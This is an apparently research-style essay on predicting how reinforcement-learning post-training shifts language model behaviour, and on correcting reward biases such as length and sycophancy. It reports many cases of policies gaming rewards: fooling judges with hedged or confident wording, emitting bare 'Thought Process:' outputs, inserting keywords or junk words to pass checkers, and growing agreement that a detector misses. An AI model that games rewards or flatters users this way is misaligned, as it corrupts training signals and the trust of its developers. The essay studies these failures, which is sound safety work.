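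The link between endorsement and length depends on how one measures endorsement. The models also gave a separate one-word verdict on each post. When the verdict cleared the poster, the model's answer was 15 characters shorter, with an interval that just includes zero. The two labels agreed on 72% of answers. When the team put both into one regression, the verdict's coefficient changed from −15.0 to +16.7, while endorsement's stayed about the same at −128.7. A developer who included only the verdict would conclude that flattery and length are almost unrelated.

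If a reward deducts 0.1 points for every 100 characters and is otherwise unrelated to endorsement, the 124.5-character gap gives a first-order forecast that endorsement rises by at most three percentage points per unit of λ. But each model answered each post only once, so the gap comes from comparing different models, and samples from a single policy might show a different gap. Short answers also need not be flattering, since a model can learn to disagree briefly. When the team trained a model with a length penalty, its answers became shorter, but it was not significantly more likely to give in when users challenged it.

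Training can even couple the two features in the opposite direction from the sample. According to the team's survey, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward either verbosity or sycophancy also did more of the other. In the Reddit answers, endorsement was associated with brevity. The models, prompts and measures all differ, so the two findings don't contradict each other. One would expect both if the gradients for verbosity and sycophancy point in similar directions, even where long answers are less flattering.

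## Variables left out of the regression that the policy finds

So far, most of the errors have involved features that the developer had listed. Training can also change things that nobody put in the regression, such as a property the developer didn't think of, a behaviour too rare to turn up in the sample, or a side effect of the training algorithm. The consequences depend on how the missing variable behaves among ordinary answers:

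| Missing from the regression | Coefficients of the listed features | First-order forecast for the listed features |
|---|---|---|
| A property that goes with a listed feature | Wrong as estimates of effect | Right |
| A property unrelated to the listed features | Right | Right |
| A behaviour almost absent from the sample | Hardly affected | Right until the behaviour spreads |
| A push from the training algorithm | Not affected | Can be wrong from the first step |

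In every row, the regression also gives the developer no forecast for the missing variable itself. The first three rows assume that optimisation only reweights the base policy's answers.

### A missing property that goes with a listed feature

Let x be a listed feature and z an unlisted one, and let the reward be βx + γz plus noise unrelated to both. A regression on x alone gives

b = β + γ · Cov(x, z)/Var(x)

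The second term is called omitted-variable bias. In the developer's example, it raised the slope on confidence from 0.2 to 0.80 when length was missing: 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.80. With several listed features, the fraction becomes each feature's coefficient in a regression of z on all of them, so one missing property can bias many coefficients.

The biased coefficient b still predicts the first-order drift correctly, as λ · b · Var(x). Replacing b with the true effect β would give the wrong drift. Suppose the missing property lowers the reward, with γ = −1. The slope for confidence is then 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so training will make answers less confident, even though rewriting a single answer to sound more confident would raise its score.

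The missing property may also earn no reward itself and change only because it tends to occur with something that is rewarded. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the team had altered it to also give 1 to any output containing a chosen word.

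When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of mostly correct working. When it was "python", the policy began writing Python-like code and giving an arbitrary number as the code's output. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an unaltered program, in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers.

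Editing the outputs would not have revealed the danger, because a correct solution stays correct when the word "python" is inserted. Reweighting them by the ideal tilt would not have revealed it either. Correct answers scored 1 with or without the word, so reweighting could only have made them more common on every prompt, from a starting accuracy of about 20%. The collapse must therefore have come from something that reweighting leaves out. Presumably the policy learned a habit of writing code and applied it to all the sums, including those it could have solved. Once nearly every output contained the word, all rewards were equal and no longer favoured correct arithmetic.

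### A missing property unrelated to the listed features

If z is uncorrelated with every listed feature, the bias term is zero, so the coefficients and the first-order forecasts for the listed features are correct. But the policy also moves along z, by λ · γ · Var(z), and z appears in the regression only as part of the residual.

The larger the residual, the more the omitted variables could matter. Under weak optimisation, the average reward rises by λ times its variance, and a fraction 1 − R² of that rise comes from outside the regression. The best fits by Eshuijs and colleagues had an R² of 0.48 for advice on risky behaviour and 0.24 for the therapy chatbot. If these values held for answers to the same prompt, 52% and 76% of the initial gain in reward would come from something other than the listed features.

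That gain may be spread across many properties. With rewards scaled to a variance of 1, a single missing property that accounted for the whole 52% would drift by 0.72 standard deviations per unit λ, slightly more than the best combination of listed features. If a hundred independent properties shared the 52% equally, each would drift by only 0.07 standard deviations, and probably nobody would notice.

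Some of the residual may also be noise that the policy can't learn to produce, as when a judge gives the same answer different scores on different occasions. For a checker that makes purely random errors, Gupta and Joshi show that the learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

but still points in the right direction while J is positive. In one experiment they cite, a model's accuracy on a maths benchmark rose from 4.8% to 72.0% although the team had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. So a large residual may be harmless noise or may hide a property that the policy will exploit, and R² can't distinguish the two.

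### Behaviours almost absent from the sample

Suppose one in 10,000 of the base policy's answers contains a trick that adds 5 points to its score. A sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no example of the trick. At λ = 2, the tilt multiplies the odds of the trick by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so the trick appears in about 69% of the outputs. The KL divergence is 5.7 nats, about the same as in the Gaussian example at λ = 3, where the forecast was exact.

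Even if a developer knew about the trick, a first-order forecast would predict a change of only 0.1 percentage points. Forecasting the log odds would work, but this requires estimating how often the trick occurs and how much reward it adds. The developer would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Real training also has to sample the trick before it can reinforce it. With 1,024 outputs per batch, the trick first appears after about ten batches on average, and about one run in twenty won't have produced it after thirty. Under GRPO with groups of 16, the output that contains it gets a standardised reward of at most 3.9, whether the trick adds 5 points or 500. In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a rare action had to win in about 35 groups before a run had an even chance of learning it. If the same threshold applied here, reaching it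 would take about 340 batches. The tilt is therefore a poor guide to when a rare behaviour takes over, and a short run may end before it does.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this directly by setting a behaviour's starting probability themselves. The behaviour was producing a particular film quotation word for word. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the quotation more likely and another to make it almost impossible, then trained all the versions with a reward for producing it. The table gives the share of outputs containing the quotation, before and after:

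| Model | Made more likely | Unmodified | Made almost impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

An ideal tilt of fixed strength would raise the log odds of the quotation equally in every version of a model that can produce it. In the smallest model, they rose by 5.0 where the team had made the quotation more likely but by only 0.8 in the unmodified version. Even the successful run from 3.5% showed no progress for its first 40 steps. A developer who checked that run at step 30 would have concluded that the quotation was not going to spread. (The zeros come from 10,000 outputs each, so they don't exclude a rate of one in 10,000.)

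The team then gave partial credit for coming close to the quotation, and the unmodified 1.7-billion-parameter model reached nearly 50%. Another model solved a competition maths problem 3.9% of the time. Training it on the final answer alone raised this to 10.2%, while giving credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Partial credit lets a policy reach a rare behaviour through more common ones. A regression may then correctly predict that the early steps will become more common, but fail to predict the rare behaviour they eventually lead to.

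A rare behaviour can also spread because it tends to occur in good answers. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with many three-token phrases in place of the single word. For each phrase, they used an accurate checker to measure whether outputs containing it were better or worse than average, and called this the phrase's conditional advantage. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could spread along with correct working, while those that appeared with wrong answers tended to disappear, even though the altered program rewarded them.

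What the policy finds also depends on the model it starts from. In another of their experiments, the program rejected every answer in English, so at first almost nothing earned a reward. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model kept answering in English but inserted repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. A developer who knew the exact reward could not have predicted from it which of these would happen.

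### Pushes from the training algorithm

Some changes in behaviour come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found one such effect in GRPO, which divides each output's contribution to the update by the output's length.

Take a group with two correct and two wrong answers, one of each 100 tokens long and the other 400. Correctness alone determines the reward, so length has a coefficient of zero and no covariance with reward. GRPO gives them the following weights:

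| Answer | Standardised reward | Weight after division by length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 |

The update favours the short answer among correct ones and discourages the long answer less among wrong ones, so wrong answers get longer relative to correct ones. In this balanced group, the weights on short answers cancel out, and so do the weights on long answers. The average length of all answers therefore needn't change at first, and a developer who tracked only that average could miss the effect. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that on hard questions, where most answers are wrong, the update favours longer answers overall.

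Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by length or by the group's standard deviation. Answers got longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had nearly levelled off, and wrong answers to test questions were much longer than under Dr. GRPO. So the algorithm caused only part of the growth in length. The team also found the division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the published PPO objective doesn't include it, so a developer has to check the code as well as the name of the algorithm.

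Later work mostly supports this account. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones under GRPO, but this alone doesn't identify the cause, since hard questions may lead to both long answers and mistakes. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones, and found the same trends in performance with and without the length bias. The bias may therefore affect the length of answers more than their quality.

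GRPO causes a different problem when it divides by the standard deviation, because this gives more weight to questions the policy nearly always or nearly never answers correctly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the result, for large groups, as training on 2·arcsin√p instead of p, where p is the probability of a correct answer.

Dividing by the reward's standard deviation can reverse the sign of a forecast. Suppose half the questions have p = 1/2 and a covariance of +0.10 between a feature and the reward, and the other half have p = 1/16 and a covariance of −0.06. The average covariance is +0.02, so the first-order forecast is that the feature will become more common. Dividing each covariance by its group's standard deviation, 0.50 or 0.24, changes the average to about −0.02, so GRPO would make the feature less common. This error is easy to avoid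 by standardising the rewards within each prompt before computing the covariance, as the forecasting rule used for Beam does. No such adjustment to the reward would reproduce the length bias, which acts in opposite directions on correct and wrong answers.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The regression predicts no change, because a random reward has zero covariance with every feature on average. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

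Shao and colleagues blamed clipping, which stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a fixed proportion. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping might therefore favour what the policy already does often, which for this model included reasoning in code.

Others suspect that the model had seen the benchmark. It could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also disputes the clipping explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also gain.

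Liu and colleagues found that the same Qwen model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard prompt format and 69.0% with no format, which makes the gain less surprising. A training run could have achieved much of that 18-point improvement by changing how the model responded to the prompt, without teaching it any mathematics.

Clay and colleagues reproduced the gain for Qwen when they trained on 100 maths prompts. With 10,000 general chat prompts, accuracy hardly rose on one maths benchmark and fell on another. Random rewards on 100 maths prompts also cut an OLMo model's accuracy on school maths from 86% to about 32%, but hardly affected its general knowledge. They conclude that training on a narrow set of prompts strengthens whatever the model already tends to do on such prompts, right or wrong. The two sets of prompts differed in number and subject as well as breadth, so the experiment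 doesn't show which of these mattered.

The cause is unsettled, but a forecast of no change was clearly wrong in these runs. The Qwen results also show how easily a developer could attribute an improvement to a reward when a random reward would also have produced it.

### Exploits that developers found during training

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such case. To teach Beam to admit ignorance, the company had a judge sort answers into five levels, from best to worst: confident correct answers, hedged correct answers, admissions of ignorance, hedged wrong answers and other wrong answers. The policy learned to exploit the fact that the judge inferred confidence from an answer's wording.

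The company doesn't describe the exploiting answers. It replaced the five levels with three, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for admitting ignorance and 0 for a wrong one. It also told the judge to penalise answers that were empty or offered several alternatives, and to treat hedged answers as admissions of ignorance. These changes suggest that the policy had been hedging its answers as well as sounding confident. A regression with a single feature for confident wording might then have missed part of the exploit.

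Some of Beam's training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. After Beam was trained on these tasks, the company noticed that it also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. A regression fitted to the reward for ordinary conversations could not have predicted this, because the incentive came from other prompts with a different reward. The company then added two graders that lowered the conversational reward, one when a response included unnecessary content, such as these questions, and one when it withheld content. The questions became less frequent.

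With Beam's first training recipe, the conversation rating peaked early and then collapsed. Reflection AI could see the collapse because it rated checkpoints on 455 separate prompts with its calibrated judge, not with the reward model that the policy was exploiting. Reflection AI doesn't name the exploits.

It also reports that when only a program checked whether answers followed formatting and wording instructions, the policy followed those instructions without properly doing what the user had asked. The company then required a judge to confirm that each answer addressed the request.

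Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which 94% of a run's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly to empty outputs. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so even someone with a perfect description of the starting policy and the reward could have predicted only the probability of a collapse.

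### Were the exploits visible beforehand?

A defender of forecasting could reply that most exploits already occur at low rates in the starting policy, so a developer who looked harder would find them. This reply has some merit, because a policy can't reinforce an output it never samples. In the experiments of Clay and colleagues, a reward for the exact quotation had no effect when the starting rate was close to zero.

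*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) gives the reply its best support. Gupta and Joshi examined coding tasks whose tests accept some incorrect programs, and measured where this happened before training. They report that 16 samples per task were enough to predict where training would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem. But the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps, so training doesn't necessarily amplify an exploit found in the starting policy.

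A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers at the start of training is not necessarily safer. When Egashira and colleagues had their checker accept sums that were slightly too high or too low, accuracy levelled off below what correct rewards achieved. When it accepted errors in only one direction, it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training ended with even lower accuracy.

Deliberately planted exploits also differ in how long they take to spread. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a judge known biases, such as favouring answers that praise themselves. Gupta and Joshi report that policies began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to exploit the biases least connected with the task, and a test run of 50 steps would have missed all six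 exploits.

Among Beam's problems, the reply fits the confidence exploit best, since any sample of answers contains both confident and hedged wording. It fits the unnecessary questions badly, because Reflection AI reports noticing them after training on the tool-use tasks. Even if the starting policy had asked a few such questions, the reward for ordinary conversations would not have shown that training on other tasks would make them more common.

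A developer's sample is also tiny compared with what a training run produces. Reflection AI generated more than 100 million outputs in four weeks while training Beam for coding and other agentic tasks. Even if the policy had never changed, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per output would have occurred about 100 times. A sample of 500 outputs would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing it.

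## What happens when a fitted coefficient is subtracted from the reward

When a developer finds that a reward favours long answers, the most common fix is to take the regression coefficient for length and subtract that many points per unit of length from every score. The result depends on which coefficient the developer subtracts and on how length correlates with other features in the policy's own answers.

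### Which coefficient to subtract

In the fit r = L + 0.2C, length and confidence have a correlation of 0.6. The developer could subtract length's coefficient in this fit, 1.0, or the slope from a regression on length alone, 1.12. Multiplying the remaining coefficients by Σ gives the following drifts, in standard deviations per unit λ:

| Training reward | Drift in length | Drift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
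| Uncorrected: L + 0.2C | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| After subtracting 1.0 × L: 0.2C | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| After subtracting 1.12 × L: −0.12L + 0.2C | 0 | 0.128 |

Subtracting 1.0 means that padding no longer affects the reward. Answers still get slightly longer, because confident answers receive a higher reward and tend to be long. Subtracting 1.12 keeps the average length where it was, but only because the shorter of two equally confident answers now receives a higher reward. The better choice depends on whether the developer objects to rewarding padding or to longer answers as such.

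Subtracting c points per unit of feature i changes the drift of feature j by −λcΣ_ij. A correction for length therefore affects every feature that correlates with length, and here it makes confidence rise less. If the correlation were −0.6, perhaps because cautious phrases add words, the uncorrected reward would lower confidence by 0.40λ, and subtracting 1.0 × L would raise it by 0.20λ instead.

These figures hold λ fixed, but the correction also changes how much the rewards vary. Subtracting 1.0 × L reduces the reward's standard deviation from 1.13 to 0.20. GRPO then standardises the corrected reward, which scales it back up. Per unit λ on the standardised reward, confidence rises by 0.71 without the correction and by 1.00 with it, while the drift in length falls only from 0.99 to 0.60.

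Most real rewards also have a large residual. If the residual in this example had a standard deviation of 1, the correction would lower the standardised drift in confidence from 0.53 to 0.20 but raise the drift along the residual from 0.66 to 0.98. Training would then do more to change properties that nobody had listed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the reward before and after a correction, and they define a version that restores the original spread.

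### What audit data can't show

Lamparth and colleagues study what a developer can learn about such a correction from the audit distribution, the fixed set of outputs on which someone examines the reward. They call the coefficients of the best linear fit on this set the reward's linear reliance on the features. These coefficients describe the reward, the list of features and the audit distribution together, so the same reward can have different coefficients on another set of answers. (Their basic definition pools all prompts, but an appendix gives a version centred within prompts.)

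If the developer subtracts the fitted coefficient and repeats the regression on the same data, the new coefficient is exactly zero and the others stay the same. Every reward therefore passes this check, including the second one in the table above, for which length still drifts by 0.12λ.

To judge a correction by its results, Lamparth and colleagues compare the ideal policy for the corrected reward with the ideal policy for the original one. They ask whether the true reward, meaning what the developer actually wants, has gone up, and whether the average of any other unwanted feature has changed:

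| True reward | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The right-hand column counts changes in either direction, so "bias substitution" here doesn't always mean that a second bias has grown. For example, if confidence is unwanted, the developer's correction belongs in that column because confidence rises by 0.20λ instead of 0.80λ, a change few developers would object to.

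Their main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This applies to a reward model's accuracy at picking the better answer, win rates, regression coefficients and any combination of these. It holds even if the developer can look up the true reward of every audit answer.

The proof uses a simple example. Suppose length, confidence and correctness are independent in the audit data, each with variance 1. The training reward is the sum of all three, and the true reward is correctness alone. The regression gives a coefficient of 1 for each feature, and the developer subtracts length. Now apply the same correction to four base policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. The last columns but one give the changes that the correction causes, per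 unit λ:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length helps if a policy's longer answers tend to be less correct, and hurts if they tend to be more correct. The audit data and the rewards are the same in all four cases, so every audit score is too. In the third case, confidence rises less than it would have without the correction. But changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise more instead, and correctness still falls, so the theorem doesn't depend on the broad definition of substitution.

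A companion theorem shows that the averages of the unwanted features and the true reward over both optimised policies' outputs are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly, since those averages define the outcomes. Applying the theorem requires an independent measure of the true reward, and it does not cover features missing from the list.

When the reward is nonlinear, the choice of audit data can also change the correction. Lamparth and colleagues add the square of length to the reward, with λ = 0.25 and correlations of 0.3 between length and confidence and 0.2 between length and correctness. If the audit answers are as long on average as the base policy's, the fitted coefficient on length is 1.0. Subtracting the fitted length term from the reward lowers confidence by 0.15 and correctness by 0.10.

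If the audit answers are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the coefficient is −1.4, and subtracting a negative coefficient rewards the policy for length. Confidence then rises by 0.21 and correctness by 0.14. (A regression with an intercept would give −2, so the effect would be larger.) The less representative audit set happens to produce the better policy, but the developer could not tell this from either set of audit scores.

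### When the audit sample comes from the base policy

The proof relies on the audit answers differing from the base policy's answers. Benchmarks for reward models, which use fixed collections of answers, usually have this mismatch, and so do the coefficients in *SEAL*. A regression on fresh answers from the base policy avoids it because the sample contains the correlations that determine the outcome.

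Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this. If the audit sample comes from the base policy and λ is known, a developer can reweight the answers by the ideal tilt for each reward and compare the averages. They regard this as a way to evaluate the optimised policies rather than as an audit score, but it requires no new samples.

The method gets unreliable when the optimised policy concentrates on answers that the base policy rarely gives. For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1, reweighting reduces the effective sample size to about e^(−λ²) times the original. With 500 answers to a prompt, the effective sample size is about 184 at λ = 1, nine at λ = 2 and less than one at λ = 3.

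Reweighting even a large sample shows only what the ideal tilt would do, and training through shared parameters may separate features that reweighting keeps together. The developer still needs true-reward labels to tell a successful correction from an overcorrection.

### A length penalty in a training run

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of answer. They chose these weights in advance instead of fitting them. For each weight, they did four 600-step runs with different random seeds.

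They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the model had to give an answer and a probability that it was right, and another language model graded the answers. The "ranking" row below shows the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated probability than a wrong one.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
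|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Ranking of correct above wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the decline. With the heavier penalty, the changes in length, TriviaQA accuracy, confidence and ranking were statistically significant. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked.

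Lamparth and colleagues classify this as a harmful substitution of confidence for length. They argue that reward models give hedged answers lower scores and that hedging takes up words, so a length penalty removes the hedging. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the reward model gives higher scores for stated confidence in the trained policy's answers, or whether the penalty led to more refusals.

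Most of the increase in overconfidence comes from lower accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and higher confidence accounts for only 0.04 of that growth. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the heavier penalty from 0.29 to 0.52.

The heavier penalty far more than cancelled the effect of training on length. Interpolating between the runs with no penalty and those with the lighter penalty suggests that about 3 points per 100 tokens would have kept answers at their original length. At 4 points, TriviaQA accuracy was 0.52 (interval 0.47 to 0.57), and the interval overlaps the one for no penalty. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that an excessive length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence about a penalty that only keeps length constant.

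The damage appeared on trivia questions that asked for a probability, while training used general instructions. Even a regression on fresh answers to the training prompts would not have included these stated probabilities as a feature, and reweighting those answers could not have predicted how the probabilities would change.

In another experiment, Miao and colleagues (2025) found a different side effect of the same kind of penalty. According to Lamparth and colleagues, policies trained with it still lost quality late in training, apparently because they refused too many requests. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but didn't compare how often policies refused with and without the penalty.

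### Two published corrections re-tested

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length bias using best-of-n, which needs no training. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve of score against length over answers to many prompts, then subtract the curve from the scores. This extends the subtraction of a single coefficient to rewards that vary nonlinearly with length.

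Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, change the reward model's internal representation instead. They collect the network's final hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it computes its scores, for long and short answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, and they remove the part of every hidden state h that lies along it:

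h_new = h − (p · h) p

If the score is a linear function of the hidden state, as it usually is, this again subtracts a coefficient times a feature. The feature is now whatever the network represents along p instead of the number of tokens.

Across five reward models, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval's general instructions. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size of the correlation grew from 0.103 to 0.116, and on school maths it grew from 0.076 to 0.096.

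The next table gives the same-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers that best-of-n picked using the corrected and uncorrected rewards, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve subtracted | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, curve subtracted | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
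| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion parameters | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork on Llama, 8 billion | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork on Qwen, 8 billion | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork on Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the curve fails because the team fitted it to answers pooled across prompts. In the invented example of the factual question and the essay, subtracting the pooled slope of +0.005 per word would double the bias that training responds to, by changing the same-prompt slope from −0.005 to −0.010.

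The harm was mostly small. Subtracting the curve lowered the win rate by less than two points for two of the reward models and raised it slightly for two others. On school maths, it lowered the Allen Institute model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. The re-test used the method's standard settings, without tuning them for each reward model.

Removing the direction gave better win rates for four of the five reward models. For the Allen Institute model, it gave the worst result in the table, even though it brought that model's same-prompt correlation with length close to zero. A small correlation therefore does not guarantee better answers. Lamparth also helped develop this method, so it would be useful for an unconnected team to repeat the comparison.

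Few published corrections have had this kind of test. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only in the re-test. Another 12 report better results from the optimised policy but don't track a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 don't measure how the correction changed the policy's true reward.

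### Which biases a single direction can remove

Fein and colleagues tried their method on several biases. To test for length bias, they gave the reward models correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, plus wordier versions of the correct ones. The older DeBERTa model favoured wordy solutions. Several newer models penalised them, sometimes so much that they preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. The developers of these models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest this can create the opposite bias. Removing the length direction reduced both kinds of error.

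Putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of an answer reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer by 22.6% on average, and all five models preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Removing the uncertainty direction helped here too. The models then preferred plain answers on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers where they had not.

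The method also reduced a bias towards answers in certain positions, but it did little to reduce sycophancy or a preference for the writing style of particular models. Fein and colleagues think that these biases depend more on context and are too closely tied to answer quality for one direction to capture.

### Why a corrected score can still be exploited

Some reinforcement learning methods train a critic, a network that predicts whether an answer will succeed. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) corrected a reward under unusually good conditions. They froze the critic from a run on maths problems and used its prediction as the only reward for further training of a 4-billion-parameter model.

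The critic gave lower scores to longer answers. This was partly justified, because long answers were more often wrong. But among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length still correlated at −0.43. When the team used the raw score as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning.

To correct the score, Li and colleagues sampled 512 answers from the starting policy and checked which were correct. They divided the answers into ten length groups and estimated separately for correct and incorrect answers how the score varied with length. Subtracting this variation is like subtracting a partial coefficient for length with correctness held fixed, so it preserves the difference in score between correct and incorrect answers. Their sample also came from the right policy and had true labels, two things the earlier corrections often lacked.

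Even after the correction, the policy learned to exploit the remaining link between length and score. Answers got longer or shorter depending on how strongly the team had corrected the score. Training with this reward at first gave higher accuracy than training on true labels, but the policy then lost the gain.

A threshold stopped the drift. The reward was 1 if the corrected score was above 0.5215 and 0 otherwise. An answer already above the threshold got no extra reward for a better length, so the policy had much less to gain from the remaining error. On the 512 answers, this reward agreed with the true labels 93.4% of the time, and training with it matched training on true labels. These runs had no KL penalty, and the task had clear right and wrong answers. A threshold would be harder to justify for conversations, where a good answer and an excellent one should get different scores.

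### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that starts from the desired result, a policy that agrees with the user no more often than the base policy does. Among all policies that meet this condition, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that the uncorrected reward would produce (Theorem 6). It is also an ideal tilt of the base policy, but with a penalty for agreement subtracted from the reward.

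For a yes/no label and a single prompt, the penalty has to cancel the tilt's effect on the odds of agreement:

penalty = (1/λ) · log( E₀[exp(λr) | agrees] / E₀[exp(λr) | does not agree] )

If this is negative, agreement wouldn't have grown even without a penalty, so the penalty is zero. For small λ, the formula reduces to the difference between the two groups' average rewards, which is the slope from a regression on agreement alone. The same reasoning gives 1.12 rather than 1.0 for length in the developer's example.

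With stronger optimisation, the right penalty can even have the opposite sign to the regression coefficient. In the earlier example, 20% of answers agree with a false claim, and their scores are lower on average but vary more. The coefficient for agreement is −0.5, and the uncorrected reward raises agreement to 52.8% at λ = 2. Subtracting the coefficient would give every agreeing answer a bonus of 0.5 points and raise agreement to 75.3%. The formula gives a penalty of 0.75 points, which keeps agreement at 20%. To calculate this penalty, the developer must know λ and have enough samples to estimate the highest scores.

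The penalty changes the policy as little as possible, but other features can still drift. In the developer's example, confidence still rises by 0.128λ after the developer subtracts 1.12 × L from the reward.

The penalty also needs a detector that recognises agreement reliably. If the goal is to prevent sycophancy, the detector must distinguish agreement with users who are wrong from agreement with users who are right, or the penalty will discourage both. Missed cases are a particular problem because optimisation favours them.

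Suppose 10% of the base policy's answers agree with a false claim and score 0.5 points higher, so a penalty of 0.5 would be exactly right. The detector recognises four fifths of them but misses the rest, perhaps because their wording is subtler. If the missed answers earn the same extra reward, agreement develops as follows:

| λ | Agreement according to the detector | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
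| 0 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 20.2% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 56.6% |

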